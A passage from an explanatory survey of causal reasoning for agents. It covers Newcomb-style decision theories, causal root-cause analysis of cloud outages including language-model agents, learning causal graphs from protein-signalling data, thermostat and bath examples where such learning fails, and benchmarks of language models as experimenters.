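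On this view, whether to cut the arrows is a factual question. Schwarz explains that an intervention needs a cause independent of the variable's usual causes, such as a payment for taking part in a trial. Perhaps deliberation can be such a cause, since a smoker who calculates the expected utilities may override the urge that normally determines whether they smoke. This is harder to argue in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may have foreseen the deliberation too. If so, the decision is not independent of her prediction and, by this standard, is not an intervention.

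Many causal decision theorists would take both boxes anyway. They think a choice should depend on what it can bring about, and the contents of the box are already fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes outcomes that depend causally on options from outcomes for which options are merely evidence. Evidential decision theorists reply that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, so it is strange to call them irrational. The usual answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Someone could also reward people for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but this would not make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Newcomb's predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it.

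Neal defends causal decision theory but doesn't always recommend taking both boxes. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box. If she considers both equally likely and cares about the real participant's winnings, taking one box instead of both gains $1,000,000 with probability one-half and loses $1,000 with probability one-half, an average gain of $499,500. For realistic predictors, who don't simulate anybody, Neal still recommends taking both. He also rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that the participant has in effect decided before the prediction, because people can reconsider a question and reach a new answer.

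According to Yudkowsky and Soares, evidential decision theory has a problem that the tickle defence can't solve. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if she either has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or has termites and will not pay. If she conditions on paying, the letter implies that she has no termites, so she pays.

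But paying cannot remove termites. The letter is a collider, so receiving it makes the termites and the prediction dependent. Knowing her own inclination doesn't remove this dependence, because the letter is true of what she actually does. Homeowners who would pay have termites just as often as those who would refuse, and they lose $1,000 whenever the letter comes. An agent that treats its payment as an intervention therefore refuses to pay.

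Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* to handle all these cases. A functional agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results if it occurred everywhere that procedure, or an accurate model of it, is running. It takes one box, because the predictor has modelled the procedure. It smokes, because the cancer does not depend on the procedure's output, and it refuses to pay the blackmailer.

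In Newcomb's problem, setting the policy in an ordinary causal graph gives the same answer as functional decision theory. The two methods give different answers when two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in different rooms. Each copy gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Changing one copy's policy has no physical effect on the other, so an agent that sets its own policy in the causal graph defects. An agent using functional decision theory treats both copies as computing the same function, so it cooperates.

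MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories on this dilemma, Newcomb's problem, and a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor fills the second box if she expects that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full.

| What the agent does | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its act | one box | both boxes | cooperates |
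| Sets its act | both boxes | both boxes | defects |
| Sets its policy, physical graph | one box | one box | defects |
| Sets its decision procedure's output | one box | one box | cooperates |

In the transparent version, setting a policy also changes how the agent uses what it sees. An agent that conditions on its act can already see what the boxes contain, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them, and it takes the extra $1,000. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the second box empty. An agent that sets its policy compares whole plans, and even after seeing the million it still counts the cases in which the box would have been empty. It therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, which many people find absurd.

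The more basic objection to functional decision theory is that its graph must show what would change if a fixed function gave a different output on a fixed input. That output is a fact of logic. Imagining a different one is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, and nobody has a settled account of what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid defining such a change by assuming the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the output. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to construct this graph or whether Pearl's framework can accommodate it satisfactorily.

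MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can say, even in principle, how an agent would learn this graph from observation and experiment. An agent can test the arrow from sprinkler to pavement by turning on the sprinkler, but it can't make a function return a different value. They suggest that conditioning on the policy rather than the act is probably an adequate substitute, and it requires only a record of which policies agents followed and how they fared. It seems to differ from functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

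## Cloud outages: treating a failure as an intervention by an unknown cause

In the cases so far, the agent knew which variable somebody had set or might set. When an online service fails, something has already changed one of its mechanisms, and the agent has to find out which. A web shop may consist of dozens of small programs, or services, that call one another. For example, the web page calls the order service, which calls a database. If the database slows down, everything that waits for it slows down too, and engineers may see many alarms. Restarting the web page won't help if the fault is in the database.

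The methods in this section compare measurements from before and during a failure, and most also use a graph of which service depends on which. Unlike the printer troubleshooter, they don't start with a list of possible faults and their probabilities.

### Looking for the mechanism that changed

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition*, treat a fault as an intervention that nobody planned. Usually an agent knows the intervention and predicts the results. Here it sees the results and has to recover the intervention, a task they call intervention recognition. Their program, CIRCA, relies on one criterion. A variable V is a root cause exactly when

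P(V | parents of V, during the failure) ≠ P(V | parents of V, normally)

A service that is slow only because its parents are slow still responds to them as usual, so it passes. The criterion assumes that the graph has no hidden common causes and that every fault visibly changes this distribution. Li and colleagues formally define a fault as fixing a variable's value, but the criterion works just as well for soft interventions. The faults in their simulations are soft because they add a disturbance to a variable without cutting the arrows into it.

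*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) represents the same idea with an extra node, F, which is 0 in normal periods and 1 during the failure. F has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism has changed, so finding the root causes means finding the children of F. F resembles the extra parent that Pearl gave the sprinkler, except that the agent doesn't know where F's arrows go. If a variable has no arrow from F, its parents d-separate it from F, so an agent that knows the parents' values learns nothing more about the variable from hearing that the system is failing.

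The agent also needs the value of F for each measurement, so it has to know when the failure began. By default, CIRCA treats the ten minutes around the alarm as faulty and the 110 minutes before them as normal. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) found that methods of this kind can be sensitive to the estimated starting time, which earlier work had assumed was known.

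### The largest disturbance can be downstream

In the chain database → orders → page, each variable is a response time. Requests travel from the page to the database, but delays travel back, so the causal arrows point in the opposite direction to the requests. The numbers in this example are invented. The order service makes two database queries in a row, so it takes twice as long as one query, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1.5 ms. If queries take longer than 15 ms, it sends each of them again and takes four times as long as one query. The page takes 30 ms longer than the order service, with a standard deviation of 6 ms.

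One day a disk fault slows the database to 18 ms.

| | Normal mean | Normal standard deviation | During the failure | Deviation from normal | Deviation given parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 10 ms | 1 ms | 18 ms | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Orders | 20 ms | 2.5 ms | 73 ms | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Page | 50 ms | 6.5 ms | 100 ms | 7.7 | 0.5 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations. A ranking by size of disturbance puts the order service far ahead, although it is working as its programmers intended. With 18 ms queries, it should take 72 ms, and it takes 73 ms. A ranking by changed mechanism puts the database first.

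The agent in this example knew about the repeated queries. If it had learned the order service's behaviour only from normal records, in which queries practically never take more than 15 ms, it would have expected 36 ms. The order service would then have deviated by (73 − 36)/1.5 = 24.7 standard deviations and ranked first again. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with an Oracle database. The records from before one failure contained no case with more than 1,000 waits for the log file, but the counts during the failure exceeded 1,000.

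CIRCA corrects for this by favouring causes over effects. If a variable deviates by at least three standard deviations, CIRCA adds the largest deviation among its children to its score, looking past any child that deviates by less than three. The database then scores 8 + 24.7 = 32.7 and the order service 24.7 + 0.5 = 25.2, so the database ranks first again. But this is a rule of thumb, and it can fail. If the order service were broken and the database only slightly slow, with a deviation of 3.5, the database would score 28.2 and wrongly rank first.

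### CIRCA on simulated and real failures

CIRCA gets its graph from the system's documentation. It sorts measurements into traffic, resource use, response time and errors, and assumes that within a service each kind can influence those later in this list. Between services, the caller's traffic influences the traffic of the service it calls, and the called service's response time influences the caller's.

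Li and colleagues compared CIRCA's criterion with NSigma, which ranks measurements by their deviation from normal. In 20 of 1,000 simulated faults on networks of 50 variables, a slight change at the root cause had a large effect on the whole service. In these cases, NSigma never ranked a root cause first, while the criterion always did when given the complete graph. In the 916 cases with weaker effects, NSigma scored 45% and the criterion 62%. A perfect ranking would have scored 63%, because some faults had several root causes and only one can come first.

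The advantage was smaller on 99 real failures of Oracle databases at a large bank. CIRCA scored 40% for its first choice and NSigma 32%. Without the adjustment that favours causes over effects, CIRCA scored 33%, so nearly all of its advantage came from that adjustment. The graph was still useful because the adjustment depends on it, but the bank's data give little support to the criterion itself, at least when a program has to learn normal behaviour from two hours of records. Li and colleagues also say that the adjustment needs testing on more real data.

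### How much each service contributed

An engineer may also want to know how much each of several services contributed to one extremely slow request. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, measure each contribution with a counterfactual. They model each variable as a function of its parents and a random disturbance, and infer each disturbance from the measurements. Then they estimate how likely such an extreme result would have been if a particular service's disturbance had been ordinary.

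The outlier score of a result x is

S(x) = −log P(a result at least as extreme as x)

With natural logarithms, a one-in-a-thousand event scores 6.9. If every disturbance keeps its actual value, the result is certain and scores zero. The program then replaces the disturbances with random draws, one at a time, and measures how much the score rises when it replaces each service's disturbance. The rise can depend on which disturbances the program has already replaced, so the program averages it over every possible order. This average is the service's contribution. It is called the Shapley value, and in game theory it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. The contributions add up to the full score.

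Suppose a checkout fails only if three independent conditions hold: the cache is empty (1 in 100), the backup server is down (1 in 1,000) and the customer pays by card (1 in 2). The failure then has a probability of 1 in 200,000 and a score of 12.2, of which the server contributes 6.9, the cache 4.6 and the card 0.7. All three conditions were necessary, but the card payment explains little of the failure because it is so common. In Budhathoki and colleagues' example, all four services of a retail website are slow for one customer. Their method attributes 58% of the delay's outlier score to the web service itself, 40% to the database and 1% to each of the other two services.

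These scores also help explain why the largest disturbance is often a reasonable first guess. Budhathoki and colleagues prove that if a cause has a score of at least c, and no common cause connects it with its effect, the effect will score c + 3 or more at most 5% of the time. So effects are seldom much more surprising than their causes. Standard deviations don't have this property, because they don't measure rarity directly. In the chain above, the order service's deviation of 21 was about as rare as the database's deviation of 8, because a database that slow would produce it every time.

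Li and colleagues prove that finding a changed mechanism does not require counterfactuals, while Budhathoki and colleagues consider them unavoidable for explaining a single event. Both can be right, because dividing the blame for one slow request is a different problem from finding which mechanism changed. An earlier paper, also called *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), proposed a score for how unexpected a single value is given its parents, which is close to CIRCA's comparison.

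In simulations with linear equations, counterfactual attribution ranked root causes better than plain deviations did, and it was no worse even when 40% of the graph's arrows were missing. But in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), who include two of the method's inventors, point out that it needs the functions as well as the graph. It also has to evaluate those functions at extreme values, where there are few records to learn from. *Robust root cause diagnosis using in-distribution interventions* shows that the error of such methods grows with the difference between normal and anomalous data, and proposes an alternative that evaluates the true root cause only within the normal range.

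### When two services share a hidden cause

Suppose the database and the order service run on the same computer, which nobody monitors. The computer is overloaded 20% of the time, and normally the database is slow exactly when this happens. When the database is slow, the order service is slow 90% of the time if the computer is overloaded and 50% of the time if it isn't. Then a disk fails and the database becomes slow all the time.

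Before the failure, the order service was slow in 90% of the minutes when the database was slow. During the failure it is slow in

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

of them. CIRCA's criterion would report a changed mechanism in the order service, although nothing in it has changed. A slow database used to be a sign of an overloaded computer and no longer is. This is the difference between seeing the sprinkler on and turning it on, since the failed disk is an intervention on the database. On the graph, the path is F → database ← computer → orders. The database is a collider, so conditioning on it makes the order service depend on F.

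Li and colleagues acknowledge that their Oracle graph may have had hidden common causes, because nobody recorded some of the relevant quantities.

A test of independence cannot show whether the order service is also broken, but there is a limit to what a hidden cause can explain. Suppose that in 75% of normal minutes the database is slow and the order service is fast, whereas in 60% of the minutes during the failure both are slow. If the order service's mechanism has not changed, and the fault can reach it only through the database, then each state of the hidden factors determines how the order service responds to a slow database. The states that keep it fast in the 75% must differ from those that make it slow in the 60%, so the two percentages should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 135%, so the order service must have changed too.

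The general rule is Pearl's instrumental inequality. For two-valued X and Y, if F affects Y only through X, then for every x and y

P(X = x, Y = y | F = 0) + P(X = x, Y = not y | F = 1) ≤ 1

It requires the hidden factors to be as common during the failure as before it. In the failed-disk example, none of the sums can exceed 80%. Those records are compatible with a fault in the database alone and with faults in both services.

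### Testing one mechanism at a time

Listing every such constraint for a large graph would be very difficult. RCA-DCM, the method of Rahman and colleagues, instead searches for a model that fits the data. To test the order service, it trains two causal models made of neural networks, one for the normal period and one for the failure. The two models share the order service's mechanism, but every other mechanism may differ. If no such pair can reproduce both sets of measurements, the order service's mechanism must have changed. The method repeats this test for each variable, so ten variables need ten tests instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible sets of root causes.

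Rahman and colleagues tested it on Sock Shop and Online Boutique, two demonstration web shops. The data for each shop contain 125 deliberate faults, such as an overloaded processor or lost network packets. BARO ranks variables by how much they shift, while RCD and RCG use independence tests to look for the children of F.

| Root cause ranked first | Sock Shop | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| RCA-DCM | 88.0% | 77.6% |
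| NSigma | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| BARO | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| CIRCA | 64.8% | 52.0% |
| RCG | 53.6% | 71.2% |
| RCD | 38.4% | 48.8% |

CIRCA and RCG used the true call graph, while RCA-DCM used only a generic graph in which any service might affect the one under test and a hidden cause might affect them all. RCA-DCM's lead is statistically significant on Sock Shop, but its lead over RCG and NSigma on Online Boutique is not. NSigma, which uses no causal information, beat CIRCA on both applications.

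A light tunnel, a laboratory apparatus with 38 variables and a known causal graph, provided a more direct test of hidden causes. In each of 52 cases, the experimenters had changed one variable. When the data included that variable, RCG identified it every time, RCD in 90% of cases and RCA-DCM in 88%. Rahman and colleagues then removed it from the data, which made it a hidden common cause of its children, and counted an answer as correct only if it ranked all those children above the other variables. RCA-DCM succeeded in 84.6% of cases and the next best method in 73.1%. The article's main text gives 87% for RCA-DCM, a difference of about one case. When the hidden variable had several children, RCA-DCM succeeded in 63% of cases and CIRCA in 25%.

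Even a correct answer in this test names only the children of the true cause, because the cause itself was not measured. RCA-DCM can also miss changes in the variables that were measured. Even with unlimited data, perfectly trained networks and the right graph, a good fit doesn't prove that a mechanism stayed the same, although a misfit does prove that it changed. Real data always produce some misfit, so the program ranks the variables by how large their misfit is. The light-tunnel test took as many variables from the top of the ranking as there were true causes, a number an engineer would not know.

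Errors in the graph can also lead to wrong diagnoses. A missing arrow can make a working service look broken because the model has no other explanation for its behaviour, while an extra arrow can hide a real root cause by providing another explanation. RCA-DCM is also slow, taking about 41 seconds per diagnosis in one test, compared with 0.4 seconds for RCD and 0.01 for BARO. It also needs a fair number of measurements from the failure itself. With 1,000 normal and 100 faulty measurements in a simulation, it found exactly the right set of causes in 27% of cases, compared with 35% for BARO. This is a practical problem because engineers often have only a few measurements from after the fault, or just one, as Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) note in the later conference version of *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*.

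### Ninety failures and three simple ways to use a language model

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with older methods on the RCAtlas benchmark. They screened 542 failures from eight public datasets, rejected those with problems such as contradictory labels or no visible trace of the fault, and chose 90 of the rest. Each method received the period of the failure, the measurements and a list of components, and had to rank the components by how likely each was to be the root cause.

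The three simple approaches left the investigation to the model. The first gave it a summary of the evidence and asked for an answer in a single call, the second let it query the data with SQL, and the third used Codex, a coding agent that writes and runs its own analysis programs. With three mid-tier models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), these approaches ranked a root cause first in 65–77% of cases on average. Five published agents, whose designers had fixed part of the investigation in advance, did so in 16–53% of cases, and statistical and causal methods did so in 6–39%.

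| Root cause ranked first | All 90 cases | 10 cases with numerical measurements only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% | 85.0% |
| Model with SQL queries | 72.8% | 95.6% |
| Model with a single call | 65.3% | 76.7% |
| Best published agent | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| NSigma | 38.9% | 80.0% |
| BARO | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| FaultInsight (causal) | 18.9% | 33.3% |
| CIRCA (causal) | 17.8% | 40.0% |
| RCD (causal) | 5.9% | 0.0% |
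| Random choice | 5.5% | 7.1% |

Much of the difference comes from logs, the text messages that services write as they run. In one case, a shop's cart service could no longer reach its inventory service. Inventory recorded no errors because no requests were reaching it. But the cart's log showed that inventory was refusing connections, with 43 such messages before the fault and 609 during it. The single-call method cited the message and named inventory in all three runs. NSigma and BARO could not use log messages. They had inventory's request count, which had collapsed, but they detect only increases and ranked it 372nd of 373 measurements.

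The same pattern appears across the benchmark. In 34 cases where a component ran out of a resource such as memory, NSigma was right 62% of the time and a single call to GPT-6 Luna was right 65% of the time. In 33 cases of errors, outages, wrong settings and broken connections, the evidence was mostly in logs and other event records. NSigma was right in 15% of these cases, while Codex and the SQL method, both using Luna, were right in 67%.

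The causal methods can't read logs, but neither can NSigma, so this doesn't explain why they did worse than it. Bi and colleagues blame the shortage of data. Many of the sources have thousands of measurements but only about 15 readings of each from before the fault, and half of the measurements never change. A program can't learn a graph from so little data, and RCD failed to list the root cause in 71 of 89 cases. This suggests that CIRCA also had to learn its graph from the data, although Li and colleagues designed it to use one from documentation. If so, its result of 17.8% measures how well it works without a graph from documentation.

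RCA-DCM was not among the methods tested. Its 88% on Sock Shop isn't comparable with Codex's 77%, because each Sock Shop fault came with about 360 normal and 360 faulty readings from that one small shop. The comparison also doesn't show how a causal method would perform with error-message counts among its variables, or whether a language model would do better if it could run CIRCA's criterion as a tool.

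A diagnosis should also explain how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 investigations by language-model agents and found that agents that named the right service often could not reconstruct the fault's path. It cites a similar result from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where agents identified a correct service in 76.0% of cases but followed a path verified by the benchmark's makers in only 61.5%. An engineer needs that path to check an agent's answer before restarting a database.

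## Learning the graph: protein signalling, thermostats and cholesterol

The graph for CIRCA, the outage program, came from documentation, and the printer troubleshooter's came from support engineers. A living cell has no documentation, and biologists have worked out parts of its graph over decades, mostly one link at a time. An agent in an unfamiliar system needs a faster method, and it may be able to learn the graph from passive records, experiments, or both.

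### Eleven molecules in an immune cell

When a signal reaches an immune cell, proteins inside it activate one another in chains. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) tried to recover these chains with a computer program. They measured nine proteins and two lipids in thousands of individual human T cells. Each cell counted as a separate observation, which gave the program far more data than the usual averaging over a whole sample.

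The cells came from nine experimental conditions. Two conditions stimulated the cells in a general way. In each of the other seven, the researchers added a chemical that acts on particular molecules. Five of these chemicals were inhibitors and two were activators. The researchers stopped the reactions after 15 minutes and took the measurements.

The program then searched for graphs by changing one arrow at a time. It scored each graph on how well it predicted the measurements, with a penalty for complexity. Sachs and colleagues collected 500 high-scoring graphs and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them.

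This left 17 arrows. Fifteen matched links that biologists considered well established, though one of these, between the protein PLC-γ and the lipid PIP3, pointed the wrong way. The other two had each appeared in at least one earlier report. The program missed three well-established arrows: PIP2 → PKC, PLC-γ → PKC and PIP3 → Akt. Sachs and colleagues attribute these omissions to feedback, which is common in cells, because a graph without cycles cannot represent it.

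One of the less familiar arrows ran from the protein Erk to the protein Akt, and none of the nine conditions had acted directly on Erk. Sachs and colleagues tested the arrow by suppressing one form of Erk in new cells. Akt activity fell, as the graph predicted. A third protein, PKA, was correlated with Erk in the original data, but its activity did not change significantly. The graph had predicted this too, because it contained no path from Erk to PKA.

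### What passive records leave open

Three of the proteins form a chain, Raf → Mek → Erk. Knowing Mek makes Raf and Erk independent, as it would if the chain ran backwards or if Mek were a common cause of the other two. The three graphs correspond to three ways of writing one joint distribution:

P(Raf) × P(Mek | Raf) × P(Erk | Mek)

= P(Erk) × P(Mek | Erk) × P(Raf | Mek)

= P(Mek) × P(Raf | Mek) × P(Erk | Mek)

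Passive observation cannot distinguish these three graphs, however many cells are recorded, because they are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences. The graph Raf → Mek ← Erk has the same links but adds a collider, so by Verma and Pearl's rule it is not equivalent to the other three. It implies that Raf and Erk are independent when Mek is unknown, so passive records can rule it out by showing that the two are dependent.

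The PC algorithm, a standard method devised by Spirtes and Glymour, uses this rule. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. Next it looks for colliders, which fix the direction of some links. It then directs any other link for which the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider, and leaves the rest without a direction.

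Sachs and colleagues also ran their program on 1,200 cells not treated with the targeted chemicals. It found only ten links, eight of which matched earlier reports, and missed ten others. It could not determine the direction of any link it found. The full dataset had 5,400 cells, so the smaller sample may explain some of the missing links. But more data of this kind could not have settled the direction of the arrows in a chain like Raf, Mek and Erk.

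### How an experiment orients an arrow

Suppose a chemical blocks Mek. If the true graph is Raf → Mek → Erk, Erk changes and Raf does not. If the chain runs the other way, only Raf changes, and if Mek is a common cause, both change. One experiment on Mek distinguishes all three graphs. An experiment on Raf would be less useful, because no change in Mek or Erk would fit both the reversed chain and the common cause.

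Finding the direction of one arrow can also reveal the direction of others. If an experiment establishes that Raf affects Mek, the link between Mek and Erk must point towards Erk. Otherwise both arrows would point into Mek, making it a collider, which the passive records have ruled out. Such constraints help explain how the program found the direction of Raf → Mek although nobody had acted on Raf.

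A program that scores graphs has to treat experimental data differently from passive data. The score uses the product formula, with one factor for each variable. For cells in which the experimenter set a variable, the program deletes that variable's factor, as in the intervention formula.

Suppose that proteins A and B are each high in half of all cells, and that their levels match 90% of the time (the numbers are invented). The graphs A → B and B → A fit these records equally well. An experimenter then forces B low in 20 new cells, and A is high in ten of them. Under A → B, the program drops the factor for B, and each value of A has its usual probability of 0.5. Under B → A, a low B should make A low 90% of the time, so the ten cells in which A is high are surprising. The ratio of the two scores is

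0.5²⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰) ≈ 27,000

The experiment therefore favours A → B by about 27,000 to 1. A program that kept the factor for B would treat the forced values as observations and give both graphs the same score, so the experiment would provide no evidence about the direction.

### Chemicals with more than one target

Sachs and colleagues assumed they knew which molecule each chemical acted on. Eaton and Murphy (2007), in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, dropped this assumption. They added each chemical to the graph as an extra variable and inferred which molecules it affected, allowing for several. The extra variable works like the node F in the outage programs, which had arrows to every changed mechanism. A chemical may also be a soft intervention, so they estimated a separate probability table for cells with the chemical.

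Eaton and Murphy also replaced the search with an exact calculation. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles, and seven allow about 1.1 billion. Their algorithm finds the probability of each arrow, averaged over all these graphs, without listing them. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, which limits it to about 20.

On the T-cell data, the program identified the known targets of five of the six chemicals examined. It missed the link from an inhibitor to its target, PKC. It also found that most chemicals affected several molecules, usually the intended one and some of its neighbours. For example, a chemical meant to reduce PIP2 also appeared to act on PLC-γ, its neighbour in the accepted graph. This is plausible because a chemical can act on something unmeasured that affects several of the measured molecules. In a longer manuscript, *Belief net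 structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy report that models with learned targets fitted these data better than models with assumed ones.

In tests on simulated data from a known graph, the program was less certain of the arrows when it also had to learn the targets, although it reached the right answer with enough data. Nobody can check the extra targets in the T-cell data this way. Eaton and Murphy point out that even the accepted biological graph is unlikely to be exactly right, so agreement with it is only partial evidence that a method works.

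### A heater that seems to do nothing

Most methods for learning graphs assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where d-separation requires it. Without this assumption, a program could not remove a link just because two variables looked independent. Faithfulness can fail when effects along two paths cancel exactly. A thermostat is designed to produce this cancellation, so the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence, does not apply to it.

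Suppose that the temperature of a room follows two equations:

temperature = outdoor warmth + heating

heating = 20 − outdoor warmth

The temperature is always 20 degrees. If people opening doors add small random variations, it stays near 20, but the variations have nothing to do with the heating. The covariance between heating and temperature is

Cov(heating, outdoor warmth) + Var(heating) = −Var(outdoor warmth) + Var(outdoor warmth) = 0

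A learning program would link the heating to the weather and conclude that neither affects the room. It would then predict that the room stays at 20 degrees if someone turns the heating off, but on a day when it is 5 degrees outside, the room would cool to 5.

A slightly weak heater is even more misleading. If it supplies only 90% of the heat needed to reach 20 degrees, the room is at 19.5 degrees when it is 15 degrees outside, and at 18.5 when it is 5 degrees outside. The heater's output is highest when the room is coldest, so an agent that ignores the weather would conclude that heating cools the room.

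Richard Kennaway has argued that such failures are typical of control systems. A good controller makes its output nearly independent of the quantity it controls, even though one directly causes the other. Its output instead correlates closely with whatever disturbs that quantity. Slightly changing the outdoor temperature does not restore the missing correlation, because the thermostat adjusts the heating to match. Living cells regulate many quantities, so this is a practical concern for biologists too.

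An experimenter can reveal the effect by disconnecting the thermostat and setting the heating at random. Adding a second heater while the thermostat is still on isn't enough. A real thermostat measures the room's temperature, so it would turn down the main heating and the second heater would seem to have no effect.

### A bath that has settled

Feedback can mislead a program even when faithfulness holds. Suppose that water runs into a bath from a tap and out through a drain, and that the outflow in litres per minute is

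outflow = drain opening × depth in centimetres

With an inflow of 10 litres per minute and a drain opening of 0.5, the water in the bath rises to 20 centimetres and stays there, because at that depth the outflow equals the inflow. Somebody records the outflow, the drain opening and the depth on many days, always after the level has settled. The tap and the drain opening vary independently.

In these records, the outflow always equals the inflow, so it is independent of the drain opening. The depth depends on both. A learning program will therefore infer a collider, outflow → depth ← drain opening, with high confidence in both directions. But physically, depth affects outflow, because deeper water pushes harder.

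The learned graph correctly predicts that if someone doubles the drain opening, the outflow will eventually return to 10 litres per minute and the depth will fall to 10 centimetres. But it gives the wrong outflow if someone uses a bucket to hold the depth at 10 centimetres without touching the drain. Because depth has no effect on outflow in the learned graph, it predicts that the outflow will stay at 10 litres per minute. The outflow actually falls to 5, and the bucket has to remove the rest.

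Denver Dash described this general problem in 2005. Letting a system settle and then intervening in the resulting graph can give a different answer from intervening in the moving system and then letting it settle. The second procedure matches what happens when someone acts on a real system. More records of settled baths would not help, because the learned graph already fits them perfectly.

The remedy is to model how the system changes over time, with separate variables for the depth now and the depth a minute later. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) derives causal models of a system's equilibrium from models of its changes over time, assuming the system is stable. Models of change over time require measurements of the system as it changes. Sachs and colleagues could not follow individual cells over time because their method preserves each cell at a single moment.

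### Two ways to change total cholesterol

An arrow can also be misleading because the variable at its tail combines different causes. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol. Its main components are LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which they treat as protective.

Suppose that ten extra units of LDL raise a person's risk by one percentage point, while ten extra units of HDL lower it by two (the numbers are invented). Raising total cholesterol by ten units then raises the risk by one point if the increase is all LDL, lowers it by two points if it is all HDL, and lowers it by half a point if it is split equally. The intervention do(total cholesterol = 210) therefore has no definite effect on risk.

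This can be hard to see in passive records. If people whose totals differ by ten units typically differ by eight units of LDL and two of HDL, their risks differ by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. A program that has only the total would report an effect of 0.4, which describes the usual mixture of LDL and HDL in that population. A new drug is unlikely to change the two in the same proportions. Adjusting for age, diet and every other common cause would not solve the problem.

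A randomised trial measures the effect of one drug on heart disease, but it doesn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol will be equally good. If the agent has separate measurements of LDL and HDL, it can replace the total with these two components. Otherwise it has to consider that the variable it wants to set may be a mixture, and leave more questions about its effects unanswered.

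### Changing one mechanism at a time

All these methods assume modularity, but Nancy Cartwright argues that many systems lack it. In her view, causal relations depend on how a machine's parts are arranged, and one arrangement can support several relations at once. In her example, the shape of a carburettor's chamber helps determine how the fuel flow responds to the pedal, but it also affects other relations in the engine. A mechanic who reshapes the chamber to change one relation will change the others too.

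Daniel Hausman and James Woodward reply that the modeller has then written the wrong equations. They think each equation in a correct causal model should describe a distinct mechanism, and that mechanisms are distinct only if it is possible in principle, though not necessarily in practice, to interfere with one without changing the others. If two equations can't change separately, they describe parts of a single mechanism.

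For the carburettor, the modeller could add the shape of the chamber as a variable with arrows to everything it affects. Reshaping the chamber is then an ordinary intervention on that variable, and the other mechanisms stay as they were. This works well for someone who already understands the engine. But it makes modularity a test of whether a model is correct, so an agent that has just learned a model from data can't assume the model is modular. The agent still has to find out by experiment whether its variables can change separately. It can be hard to find an action that changes only one, as with the T-cell chemicals that also affected neighbouring molecules.

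### Language models as experimenters

A language model may have learned in training that Raf activates Mek. To test whether models can also discover a graph, researchers give them invented systems where such knowledge is useless.

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) tested models on 48 systems of four to seven variables, with linear equations and random noise. Each model received 15 to 50 passive records. It could then run a small number of experiments, setting one variable at a time and seeing 10 to 25 new samples from each, before submitting a graph. For comparison, they ran the PC algorithm with a simple rule for experiments: set the variable with the most undirected links and see which of its neighbours respond.

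The F1 score in the table combines the share of submitted arrows that were correct with the share of true arrows that the method found. The last three columns cover the tests with experiments.

| | F1, records only | F1, with experiments | Submitted arrows that were right | True arrows found | Errors per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 7.3 |
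| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% | 9.3 |
| Random graph | 23.6% | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 8.2 |

Experiments tripled the PC algorithm's score but did not help either language model. The algorithm scored poorly on passive records largely because it left arrows undirected when the evidence did not determine their direction, whereas the language models tended to guess. Sonnet did better than the algorithm on the two levels with the fewest and noisiest data, where the algorithm's independence tests are unreliable.

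Deb and colleagues also gave the models tools for calculating correlations and testing independence. With these tools, experiments raised Sonnet's score from 15.0% to 28.0% and GPT-5.4's from 13.3% to 18.8%. Both models still scored lower than without the tools, because they ran more tests and submitted fewer arrows.

We can infer little from these results about how well a current agent could do. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and neither could write code. An agent that can write code could simply run the PC algorithm. The benchmark also excludes systems in which effects nearly cancel, so none of its puzzles resembles the thermostat.

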